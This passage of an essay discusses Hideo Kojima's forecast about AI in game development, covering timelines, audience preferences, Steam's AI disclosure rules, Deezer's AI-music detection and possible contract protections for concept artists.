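Five years already looks too long for AI to take the lead in coming up with ideas for small, separate tasks. Models from 2025 could produce better-rated solutions to practical problems than teams of people, and a studio has many tasks of similar size, such as naming a ferry or planning a side quest. For leading a whole game, ten years might be right or much too long, and nobody has good evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2036. Zhuo and colleagues found diminishing returns from increasing model size, which is a reason to expect slower progress, but companies also improve models by other means.

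Audiences may take longest to change, because their preferences depend partly on who made the work. Players who like the idea of a person behind a game might choose a slightly flawed one made by a person over a perfect one made by AI. Kojima benefits from this more than most directors, since many people buy his games because he made them. Background artists get little protection from it, because few players learn their names.

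His estimate also leaves out people such as illustrators. AI can make their work less enjoyable long before it takes a leading role, so the next five years may not be fine for them.

### What "unrestricted" could mean

Kojima's forecast depends on AI remaining "unrestricted". A government could limit how capable AI becomes, for example by restricting the training of more powerful models, or it could limit what people may do with AI.

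Limits on AI development would help with only part of Kojima's worry. If every company stopped improving its models, studios could still use today's image generators to replace drawing. Stopping development would protect directors, whose work AI can't yet do well, much more than concept artists. Protecting the artists would require limits on the use of AI, and Kojima can't want very strict ones, because he welcomes the shorter schedules AI allows.

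Disclosure rules are the most common limit on AI use in games and music. Developers on Steam must disclose whether and how they used generative AI, and their answer appears on the game's page under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure", as VGC's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025) explains. Steam's owner, Valve, relies on what developers tell it, so a game without a disclosure may still contain AI-made material. Some users have asked for a filter that excludes games that disclose AI use, but Steam doesn't have one. A programmer has released a browser extension that makes the disclosures easier to see. Valve has said it would rather improve how people find games than restrict who can sell them.

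Deezer checks the sound itself for traces of AI music generators rather than relying on declarations. It labels the albums it detects and stops recommending their tracks. This catches people who would never admit to using AI, but a detector can make mistakes, and Deezer labels only fully AI-generated music. A song with an AI-written melody and a human singer could go unlabelled. Some governments also require labels, including China since September 2025.

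AI labels protect buyers' right to information. Deezer's ban on recommending AI tracks and its refusal to pay for fraudulent streams protect musicians' income. Performers' union agreements protect consent and pay, and the American rule on human authorship determines who can own the result. None of these limits requires a studio to leave people the part of the work they enjoy. A game without an AI disclosure could still come from artists who hated tracing photographs under time pressure.

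Some of the limits could indirectly protect artists' enjoyment of their work. If enough players avoid games that disclose AI use, studios have a commercial reason to let people draw. The authorship rule is another reason, because a company that can't own a generated character may prefer to have an artist design it. But players may stop caring, and a studio can satisfy the authorship rule with far less human work than an artist would like to do.

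A limit meant to protect the enjoyment of creative work would have to apply inside the studio. A contract could, for example, give concept artists the right to draw the first sketches of a character before anyone uses an AI generator. That would preserve much of the trial and error Kojima values and still let AI speed up later stages. It would also slow the work at the stage where AI is most convenient, so employers would probably agree to it only if artists had a union strong enough to insist, or a director who cared as much as Kojima says he does.
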